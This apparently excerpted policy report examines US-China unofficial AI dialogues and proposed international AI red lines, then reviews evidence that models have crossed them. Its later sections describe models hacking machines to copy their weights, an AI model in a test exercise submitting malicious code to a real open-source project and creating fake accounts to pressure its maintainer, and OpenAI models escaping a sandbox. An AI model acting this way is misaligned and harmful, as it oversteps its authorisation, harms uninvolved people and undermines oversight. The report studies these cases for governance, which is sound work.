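### Human control of nuclear weapons

In April 2024, Brookings reported a common understanding between the two teams that humans, not AI, "must maintain control over and be responsible for the final decision" on nuclear use. Seven months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement used similar wording but did not mention responsibility.

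Kahl told the 2025 webinar he was proud that the presidents had endorsed "this principle", but he did not quite claim that his dialogue had caused it. He had left the Pentagon by then, so he was speaking as the dialogue's leader, not as a negotiator of the statement. Forrest, who helped pay for the talks, went further and attributed the progress to the glossary. That is hard to believe, because defining "lethality" does not settle who should control a government's nuclear weapons.

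The American government did not need persuading, because in 2022 the Pentagon had publicly promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons. Schneider noted that the United States had published policies on military AI while the dialogue was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones. In Lima, China's leader agreed to the nuclear commitment too.

The track II talks probably made the agreement easier, but it could well have happened without them. By April 2024, a Chinese team that included retired officers had accepted the principle, so American officials could raise it with less fear of a refusal. But the governments also had official channels. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the agreement to the official dialogue in Geneva, and Kimmel says that the two governments had a working group on nuclear command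 and control in 2024.

Their influence may have been greater a year earlier. The anonymous official from the Thailand group believed that without track II talks, AI probably would not have been among the results of the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023. The subject was complicated, and officials had to feel comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their presidents. The claim is plausible, since several of these dialogues had been running for years by then. But it comes from a participant, and in late 2023 many governments were talking about AI after the release of ChatGPT.

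### Misuse by nonstate actors

At Ditchley in 2023, the scientists warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. In its April 2024 interim report, CISS listed hackers and terrorists among the risks both teams agreed on. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, by Siddiqui and colleagues, recommended that official talks cover ways to keep dangerous AI from nonstate actors. Experts in both countries had been discussing the risk from nonstate actors for more than two years when Chan and the others published their essays in January 2026.

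Governments did not take it up immediately. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi spoke of good prospects for cooperation on AI. The American side did not acknowledge discussing it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organizations. Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that AI could help people attack American banks on a large scale. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026), Mark MacCarthy, a Georgetown professor, and Carl Schonander, a former diplomat, called the model a "gamechanger" and a reason to restart official talks with Beijing. The model also caused alarm in China, where a think tank with close ties to the state published an essay on May 13, the day Trump arrived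 in Beijing, citing Mythos as an example of how quickly AI was advancing.

After that visit, Bessent said that the coming talks would be aimed at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to nonstate actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that there would be a dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), but its announcement did not say what the dialogue would cover. Chinese official language then moved closer to Bessent's. In July, the chair's statement of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), a government-backed event in Shanghai, called for preventing "the abuse and malicious use of AI". According to Xiao, it also urged cooperation against terrorist groups and criminal networks.

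Mythos is the best explanation for when Washington agreed to talk to Beijing about AI. Track II participants had been making much the same argument in January, when Washington was not yet talking to Beijing about AI, and it agreed to do so within weeks of Mythos. A presidential visit that was already planned gave both governments a convenient occasion. The experts may have influenced the choice of subject, because they had a detailed agenda ready when officials suddenly wanted one. But a finance minister worried about hackers would probably raise the subject without their advice.

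The two countries may also mean different things by this shared concern. Many leading Chinese models have open weights that anyone can download, so applying Bessent's words literally would require Chinese companies to stop releasing the weights of their best models. In his reply to Chan, Qi Haotian of Peking University wanted safeguards against specific dangerous uses but opposed broad limits on the spread of AI. Unofficial talks usefully exposed this disagreement before the official ones resumed, though nobody has resolved it.

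### The incident channel

The scientists in Venice wanted national safety authorities to report incidents to one another and prepare a global contingency plan. They imagined a new international body coordinating this work among many countries. Chan's hotlines were bilateral and had a narrower purpose. A quick conversation could help two governments avoid blaming each other if an attacker disguised an attack on one country as coming from the other. In May 2026 Xiao called for communication mechanisms for AI incidents in general, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed incident reporting and early warning, as Concordia AI reported. Xiao repeated the idea on September 3, along with her more specific proposal for contact points in the relevant agencies.

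Later that month, the two governments agreed to create what China's foreign ministry called a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). This wording is closer to Xiao's than to Chan's because it is not limited to attacks by nonstate actors.

No official quoted in these accounts attributes the channel to an unofficial dialogue, and the idea could have come from elsewhere. Governments have used hotlines since the Cold War, and the United States and China already had one for their militaries. The escape of OpenAI's models in July had just shown why AI might need one too, and Xiao used that incident in her own argument. Xi had also called in July for early warning and emergency response systems for AI, though he seems to have meant mainly systems that each country should build at home.

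The participants may have more influence on how the channel works than they had on its creation. At a Brookings discussion in October, Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which the governments would begin by sharing a little information about incidents, some of it already public, without first negotiating detailed disclosure rules. The Thailand group's exercise suggests that the governments will also have to work out how to make such messages credible.

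### Where the talks have fallen short

Xiao and Zhu write in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the Brookings-Tsinghua talks "progressed haltingly" for much of their history. Xiao told the 2025 webinar that the dialogue had met its original aims by building understanding and trust among the experts. That is a modest result for five years of work if the experts' governments continue to distrust each other. Xiao admitted that political tension had limited everything else and that new sanctions made each round harder.

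The failure at Geneva in May 2024 is more awkward for the track II participants. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for that meeting. According to Singer, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Ryan Hass, who runs Brookings' China center and takes part in the dialogue, called the official meeting "shambolic" and thought that neither side had prepared properly. One of track II's main purposes is to help governments understand what the other side wants to discuss, but after nearly five years of such talks, the two delegations still arrived with different agendas.

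The experts also disagreed about where the technology was going. Many American participants took seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, doubted in 2025 that current methods would lead to AGI. His colleague Dong Ting explained the difference by saying that Chinese startups needed to make money quickly and had less room to pursue distant goals. People who don't expect AGI have little reason to negotiate limits on it. The disagreement has since narrowed, and Xiao reports that the heads of two leading Chinese AI companies now discuss AGI in public.

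Kimmel found another gap, between track II participants and former US officials who had negotiated with China. In a survey, seven of the former officials and six track II participants rated 12 possible subjects for an official dialogue. Both groups thought most of the subjects valuable, but the former officials rated only two as more likely than not to produce results: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The track II group was more hopeful about nearly all the subjects. The survey is weak evidence, because it had only 13 respondents, all of them Kimmel's contacts or people they had recommended. But its results would fit the idea that people who spend years in friendly discussions forget how hard it is to get a government to agree.

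Hass and David Edelman acknowledge these limits in their Brookings podcast. Edelman does not think a track II dialogue can ever claim better access than official talks. He hopes only that it contributes better ideas than governments would otherwise have. In his experience, the wider relationship between the two countries constrains every conversation, however academic. Hass describes progress as "jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by a sudden advance. That may be true, but it also makes any number of fruitless meetings look like preparation for the next success, so a funder who accepts it should decide in advance how long to wait for results.

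Countries other than the United States and China have had little part in these dialogues. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is bilateral by design. IDAIS is broader, but the published lists of signatories from its first four meetings include no institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. At a United Nations conference in Geneva, Edelman met many people whose countries felt like "receivers, not givers" of AI rules. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the essays on nonstate actors, argues that cooperation between Washington and Beijing is necessary but far from sufficient, because an attacker can use whichever country's AI has the weakest safeguards. He proposes that the two countries agree on red lines first and then promote them through the UN. Governments that already feel like receivers of AI rules may not welcome red lines agreed without them.

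## What a red line on AI would prohibit

Before a government accepts a red line, it will want to know exactly what it would have to give up. The World Economic Forum (2025) says a red line should cover well-defined, measurable behavior, prevent obviously unacceptable harm, and apply in the same way everywhere. Harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as an engineered plague, are easy to identify, but the behavior that leads to them is much harder to define.

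### Who has to obey, and when a breach shows

| | Who has to obey | What breaks the line | When a breach becomes visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use line | States, companies and people who use AI | A forbidden act, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Often only after harm; a secret military arrangement may never come to light |
| Capability line | Developers, supervised by their governments | A system that can or will do something forbidden | When someone tests the system, or when it causes an accident |
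| Development line | Developers and the data centers they use | A forbidden step in building a system, such as a very large training run without agreed safeguards | During the work, if someone is monitoring the computers |

The same concern can lead to a red line on how people use AI or on what AI systems can do. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, illustrates this with impersonation. A use line forbids people to direct an AI system to mimic someone, while a capability line requires developers to build systems that never pretend to be human, even when a user tells them to. If a fraudster uses AI to pose as a bank manager on a video call, the fraudster has crossed the use line, and the developer had already crossed the capability line by building a system that could do this.

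Most existing prohibitions are use lines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union. Prohibitions there address what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". These governments can prosecute a fraudster at home, but they cannot license or tax the foreign company that trained the model.

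Capability lines can work earlier, but they require much more of developers. The essay on the OECD's website would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will stay within the lines, much as the operator of a nuclear plant must prove that a serious accident is extremely unlikely. It acknowledges that the developers of many current language models probably cannot do this. A strict capability line with that burden of proof could therefore ban most of today's frontier models, however well they behave. The essay accepts this, arguing that people should not have to run a substantial risk of extinction because developers do not understand their own technology. A government that thinks it is in an AI race will find such a ban much harder to accept.

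A development line does not require anyone to predict how a finished model will behave. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted governments to register training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, and a ban on unregistered runs would be a development line. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports that experts at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and law held in London in December 2025, noted that more efficient methods may let developers reach the same capability with much less computing power. A fixed limit would then weaken every year unless somebody kept lowering it.

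### Company thresholds

Leading developers already have internal rules that look like capability lines. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, they promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign for an international agreement, treats the resulting company policies as early versions of red lines.

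But the phrase "unless adequately mitigated" makes a large difference. Suppose a company finds that its new model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Under a typical threshold, the company could release the model after adding filters and guarding its weights more closely, but a red line against that capability would prohibit release even with those safeguards.

The strictest company rules come closer to a prohibition. If a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability, OpenAI's policy is to "halt further development" until the company has specified good enough safeguards. But OpenAI can decide on its own to end the pause or rewrite the policy. *AI Red Lines*, a research agenda from November 2025, argues that company thresholds are often so weak or vague that a developer can reinterpret them to allow its next model.

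There is still a good argument for thresholds, because knowledge that helps a beginner make a virus may also help a laboratory make a vaccine. A threshold lets people keep that benefit if the safeguards work. A red line makes sense when a single failure of the safeguards would be too terrible to risk.

### The five Beijing red lines

The scientists in Beijing gave each of their red lines only a sentence or two and described the list as incomplete. The verbs in IDAIS's text determine what each line restricts. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is able to do. The line on power seeking limits what it does, and the line on weapons limits how much it helps people design them. A model that could copy itself would therefore break the replication line even if it always refused to, but a model that could seize power would not break the power-seeking line unless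 it tried.

**Autonomous replication or improvement.** This line rules out any system that could replicate or upgrade itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new systems that are at least as capable. Copying is fairly easy to define, because a model either is or isn't running on a computer where nobody put it. Improvement is much harder to define, and might include a system writing better instructions for itself or choosing the data for its next round of training. Read literally, the "and" means that a system breaks the line if it could do all the work itself once a person had approved. The scientists may not have intended that reading, but a rival state's lawyer could insist on it.

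**Power seeking.** Under this red line, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence". What it prohibits depends almost entirely on the meaning of "unduly". The essay on the OECD's website questions whether a persuasive answer would count, or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless task. It suggests forbidding actions that give a system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That wording avoids "unduly" but would also forbid an assistant from renting a second server at its user's request. A better test might be whether a system obtains money, accounts or computers beyond what the person in charge has allowed. This test would still miss a system that persuaded people to keep giving it more.

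**Help with weapons of mass destruction.** This line forbids AI systems to "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" such weapons. It also forbids them to violate the two conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons. "Substantially" needs a baseline, such as a search engine, a textbook or last year's model. "Design" is narrow, because a terrorist could grow a known pathogen without designing anything. The conventions partly fill this gap, since they also forbid states to produce biological and chemical weapons. But an AI system cannot violate a treaty that binds states, so the line presumably means it should not help people do what the conventions forbid. Neither convention covers nuclear weapons. Several participants at the Athens Roundtable nevertheless preferred to build on existing treaties, because they feared a newly negotiated one would be weaker.

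The red line on cyberattacks rules out any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks" and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It is unclear whether an attack is autonomous if a criminal chooses the target and the AI does everything else. Applying the line would also require a figure for "serious" losses and a way to compare money with other harm, such as canceled operations at a hospital. Testers can't wait for real losses, so they would have to agree that breaking into a copy of a company's network shows that a model could cause them.

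**Deception.** No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines. This line protects the tests on which the other four depend, since the more completely a system broke it, the safer that system would appear to the people checking it. The line does not cover lies about other things, such as a system's progress on a customer's project. "Consistently" might mean fooling every test or only most of them.

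### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

The Global Call for AI Red Lines began on September 22, 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly. It is run by two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. More than 200 prominent people and 50 organizations signed at first, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, former Irish president Mary Robinson and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not.

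The text calls on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure that they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". That deadline is ambitious, since the campaign's organizers offer examples of red lines but endorse none of them, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably helped them collect signatures, because people concerned mainly about autonomous weapons and people concerned mainly about children could sign the same text. It also makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any particular prohibition.

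The examples of forbidden uses are:

- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- killing people with weapons that lack meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deceiving users into thinking that they are talking to a human
- generating child sexual abuse material or manipulating children
- manipulating large populations with superhuman persuasion

The organizers' other examples, which they list as limits on AI behavior, concern dangerous hacking agents, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. Several of these actually restrict what developers release. Taken literally, the shutdown rule could forbid open weights, because a developer cannot switch off copies that strangers have downloaded. Signing the call does not commit Z.ai to this example, which benefits the company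 because it has published open weights.

In the six months after the launch, the organizers took part in six workshops in five countries, from New York to New Delhi. They report that the same six areas of concern "surfaced independently" every time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. "Independently" seems too strong, because the workshops were part of one campaign that had already circulated its examples, and people who attend a meeting about red lines are likely to have read them.

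The Athens Roundtable was one of the six. Its closed session on red lines brought together 76 experts from 16 countries, including some from governments and frontier AI companies. The Future Society sorts their concerns into seven areas, counting manipulation and children's safety as one. The seven cover everything in the campaign's six and add two subjects, AI control of critical infrastructure and human rights and justice. Participants discussed letting AI recommend actions in a power grid but never carry them out without a person. They also considered forbidding AI from deciding criminal sentences or monitoring people for their political beliefs. These ideas had notable support but not full consensus, according to the report.

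The two extra areas may have dropped out of the campaign's list because they would restrain governments at home. Some participants in London thought that human rights red lines would have limited reach in a world with many undemocratic states. Rights groups would object to the omission. Global Partners Digital (2026), for example, puts mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing among its priorities. The IPU, an organization of national parliaments, names four main concerns: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. The Beijing statement has no red line on manipulation. All of these lists except Global Partners Digital's include weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control, so those are probably the best candidates for a first agreement.

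### Prohibitions already in European law

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act originally prohibited eight practices, including social scoring, exploiting people's age or disability to distort their behavior, and some police use of live facial recognition. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that a system is prohibited only if it meets every condition attached to one of these practices.

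The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two prohibitions, which took effect on December 2, 2026. One bans AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two.

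These additions come close to capability lines. Under the conditions quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), someone who uses a system breaks the rule only by using it for the forbidden purpose. A company that supplies a system breaks the rule if the system exists for that purpose, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material without major technical changes and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this. So the supplier of a general image generator can be in breach without intending any abuse.

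The safeguards clause also makes this prohibition less absolute than it sounds. Good safeguards can keep an image generator legal, and consent is part of the definition of the prohibited practice when the person shown is an adult. *Chapter II*, a page on an independent website about the Act, doesn't fit these new rules, because it describes Article 5 as having "no compliance route", so that neither safeguards nor consent can make a prohibited practice lawful. Legislators have combined a prohibition with risk management of a kind companies already practice.

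In *Addition to the AI Act*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) supported a ban on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but warned that it must not cover legitimate uses. The final law exempts edits to images of adults that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown, so it does not ban software that brightens a beach photograph.

None of the ten prohibitions in the EU's AI Act covers any of the five subjects in the Beijing statement. The EU deals with the dangers of the most capable models mainly by requiring their developers to assess and reduce risks. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not apply to nuclear launch decisions. Legislators needed several paragraphs of conditions to define fake nude images, which are much easier to recognize than power seeking.

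### Hard cases

Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed both the US and Chinese governments, can find software flaws, which can help a hospital repair its software or help a criminal break in. Defenders often want a working attack as proof that a flaw is real, so developers cannot easily build a version that is useful only for defense.

The Beijing line would ban such a model if it could carry out a damaging attack by itself. It would allow a model that only found flaws for people to exploit, even though finding them may be the hardest part. The Global Call's example instead forbids the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos would probably comply with this wording.

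But the Global Call's example includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them, which depends on the defenders as well as the model. The same model might be legal where hospitals install fixes within a week and illegal where they take two months. Controlling release still seems more workable than banning the ability, because it lets defenders keep a tool they need, but it would not stop a government from keeping the model for its own attacks.

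Suppose an AI model does most of its developer's research, proposing the experiments, writing the code and interpreting the results. A researcher approves 200 of its suggestions a day and almost never refuses one. The developer complies with the Global Call's example, which requires only "explicit human authorization". The Beijing line also requires human assistance, so the developer may well be in breach of it.

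Participants at the Athens Roundtable worried about the same problem in the military, where an officer might be "rubber-stamping" a machine's decisions. They also pointed out that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems, which makes any limit on self-improvement look arbitrary. One red line they discussed would ban models from updating their own weights in real time. This line is clearer, but it would not cover the imaginary laboratory if weights there change only when a person starts a training run. If it applied to all AI, it would also ban harmless spam filters that learn continuously.

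A better red line might list decisions that a person has to make, such as starting a large training run or connecting a new model to the internet, and require a written reason for each. Inspectors could at least read the reasons, though a researcher could still let the model write them.

A biologist might ask a model why a virus keeps dying in the laboratory and get an answer drawn from published papers. One of the red lines discussed in London would forbid any information that "can assist malicious actors" in developing CBRN weapons, which would cover much ordinary biology teaching. The narrower line in the essay on the OECD's website would forbid "detailed, actionable assistance" to an unauthorized user, so someone would have to decide which biologists to authorize.

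A red line should not exempt all public information. A model can collect steps from 50 papers, put them in order and explain what went wrong at step 12, which may be the help that a beginner lacks. A more useful test is how much the model adds, which researchers can measure with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the AI and a similar group attempts it without. The Roundtable's report recommends such studies for manipulation, and they suit this case as well.

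The result can depend on the comparison group. If that group may use last year's models, each new model will seem to add only a little, and a series of small, legal steps could end with a model that makes a beginner dangerous. A red line should therefore require comparing every model with what people can do without AI.

### Two draft red lines

A use line on nuclear weapons might read:

> 1. No Party shall launch a nuclear weapon unless a human being with legal authority to order that launch has decided to do so.
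> 2. An instruction given in advance to an AI system does not count as such a decision.
> 3. Parties may use AI to detect attacks and to advise the person who decides.

Under paragraph 2, a government could not program a machine to retaliate and call that a human decision. Paragraph 3 leaves the largest gap. If an AI system reports an incoming attack and the president has five minutes to respond, the president makes the decision but may have no practical way to question the report. A minimum time for deliberation would help, but a country that fears losing its missiles on the ground would probably reject it. The draft also covers only the launch, so a person could order a launch and let AI choose the target afterwards. And a government could break the rule for years inside a secret command system without anyone outside noticing.

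A capability line on self-replication might read:

> 1. No Party shall use or release, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to use or release, an AI system that can copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there without the developer's specific approval.
> 2. An AI system has this ability if it passes the test in the Annex in at least [N] of 100 attempts with its safeguards switched off.
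> 3. A developer that discovers this ability shall isolate the system and inform its government within 24 hours.

A ban on using a dangerous AI system is narrower than the Beijing line because it does not forbid the system to exist. A developer may create one by accident, and if finding it counted as a violation, developers would have a reason not to look. But the ban needs to define "use", or a company could have a dangerous model work on its research for a year and call it testing.

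The value of N is hard to settle, because even a model that succeeds in only 1 percent of attempts will succeed about ten times if 1,000 copies each try once. Testing with the safeguards off is strict and could catch models that are simply good at managing computers, but a result obtained with them on would be meaningless once a thief had removed them. The draft's test also covers a model only as its developer built it, although anyone who downloads open weights can train the model further. The draft omits self-improvement because the negotiators would first have to agree on how much of the work a person must do.

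## Whether current AI systems have already crossed the proposed lines

The draft red line on self-replication leaves a blank for how often a model must succeed to break the rule. A low number would outlaw models that anyone can already download. The evidence on the other capability lines is fairly strong for cyberattacks and mostly secret for weapons.

### Self-replication

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in December 2024 that AI had crossed the line on self-replication, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two models the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 produced a working copy in 90 percent of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 50 percent. Neither was among the strongest models of the time, and earlier evaluations had found that even the strongest could not copy themselves.

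The test was easy, though. The models already had access to the computer where the copy would run, so they didn't have to break in, pay for anything or hide. Starting a second copy of a program on a machine you control is ordinary system administration. The team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), pointed out that other evaluations had tested only separate parts of the task, while its own required a model to complete the whole task. That is a fair reply, but the task still left out the hardest part, which is getting access to another computer and staying undetected.

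The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tested the steps of self-replication separately. Its RepliBench (2025) had tasks for obtaining computing power, stealing model weights, starting a copy and keeping it running. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that models were good at obtaining computing power and uneven at the rest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on models up to mid-2025, found two studies of replication with conflicting results, and rated the evidence "speculative".

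*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that combined the earlier steps and added a break-in. Each model received a single prompt and had to find a flaw in a website on another machine, steal login details, copy the weights and supporting software across, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

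| Model | What it copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's weights | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's weights | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's weights | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's weights | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open weights) | Its own weights | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | Its own weights | 33% | 27% |

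Strictly speaking, only the Qwen models replicated. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

These targets were also easy. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Outside a test, a model would have to find a badly protected server with enough graphics chips to run it, and Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle. The researchers also told the models to replicate. AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025, even though models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two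 years.

The Beijing line concerns ability, so the lack of spontaneous attempts does not matter. Under a literal reading, Qwen3.6-27B has crossed it. The model would also cross the draft red line if negotiators filled in the blank with 10 successes in 100 attempts, but not if they chose 50. Stronger models have come out since these tests, so new tests would probably produce more worrying results.

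### Self-improvement

The best evidence here is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

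"Twice" is a rough figure. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot easily narrow this range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster.

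Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, replied that the company seemed to have met it already. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

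The date is disputed too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer and the outsiders with the best access to it could therefore differ by almost four months about when its models crossed a threshold.

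None of this shows that an AI system can improve itself without human approval and assistance, which is what the Beijing line prohibits. METR measured how much AI speeds up a company of researchers and did not test whether AI could do the work alone. On public evidence, self-improvement is therefore the capability line that current systems have most clearly not crossed. This may offer limited reassurance, because a company could use AI to double its pace again and still comply with the line.

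### Cyberattacks

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests into one index. The group found that Mythos Preview, the version Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months). Most of the tests measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack.

The gain in finding flaws is less certain. In May, 21 notable organizations reported serious flaws at a rate 262 percent above their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so they may simply have searched harder. The maintainers of curl, one of the most heavily checked programs, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms.

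A red line against autonomous attacks depends more on whether a model can carry out an entire attack by itself. AISI tests this in simulated networks, where a model must find a route to its target and complete every step. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on these simulations. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of them, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. Anthropic also tested the model on cryptocurrency contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and it exploited every one. Because the original thefts were real, the model seems well able to cause the "serious financial losses" named in the Beijing line.

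Then a successor, Mythos 5, attacked real people during a July 2026 exercise run by AISI. Its task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, so this was not an escape like the one from OpenAI's sandbox that month. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, in which malicious code is slipped into software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of the 43 runs.

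The fake accounts also matter for the line on power seeking, because nobody had authorized Mythos 5 to create them. It is harder to say whether Mythos 5 "unduly" increased its power, since a few fake accounts on a coding website don't provide much.

Because one bad run could be a fluke, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent. The other four models did so in 1 percent or less.

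The low scores have different causes. When Opus 5 held back, it mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside its task. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as a test meant to stop bots from opening accounts, and so did Mythos 5 in the runs where it gave up. A model that stops only because it is stuck will probably go further when it becomes more capable.

### Help with weapons

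The public knows least about this line. AISI includes chemistry and biology in its testing and had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. Developers also run their own evaluations. There are good reasons to publish only general conclusions, because a full account of what a model gets right would help an attacker.

Those conclusions are often uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against misuse for such weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, but it did not say that the model had definitely passed the threshold. The company has since changed the rule, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A treaty that forbade "substantial" help would have to specify whether being unable to rule out such help counts as a violation. If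 it does, some models probably crossed the line more than a year ago; otherwise, a developer could avoid a violation by testing less thoroughly.

### Deception

Uuk and colleagues found more evidence on strategic deception than on any other dangerous property, but rated it only "weakly plausible". Many of the experiments used artificial prompts, which makes it hard to tell whether a model was pursuing a goal or imitating a pattern in its training data.

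Models on long tasks periodically summarize their own work and continue from the summary. In its investigation of the July incident, AISI edited Mythos 5's summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When AISI added a section saying not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

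Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, that the maintainer was real.

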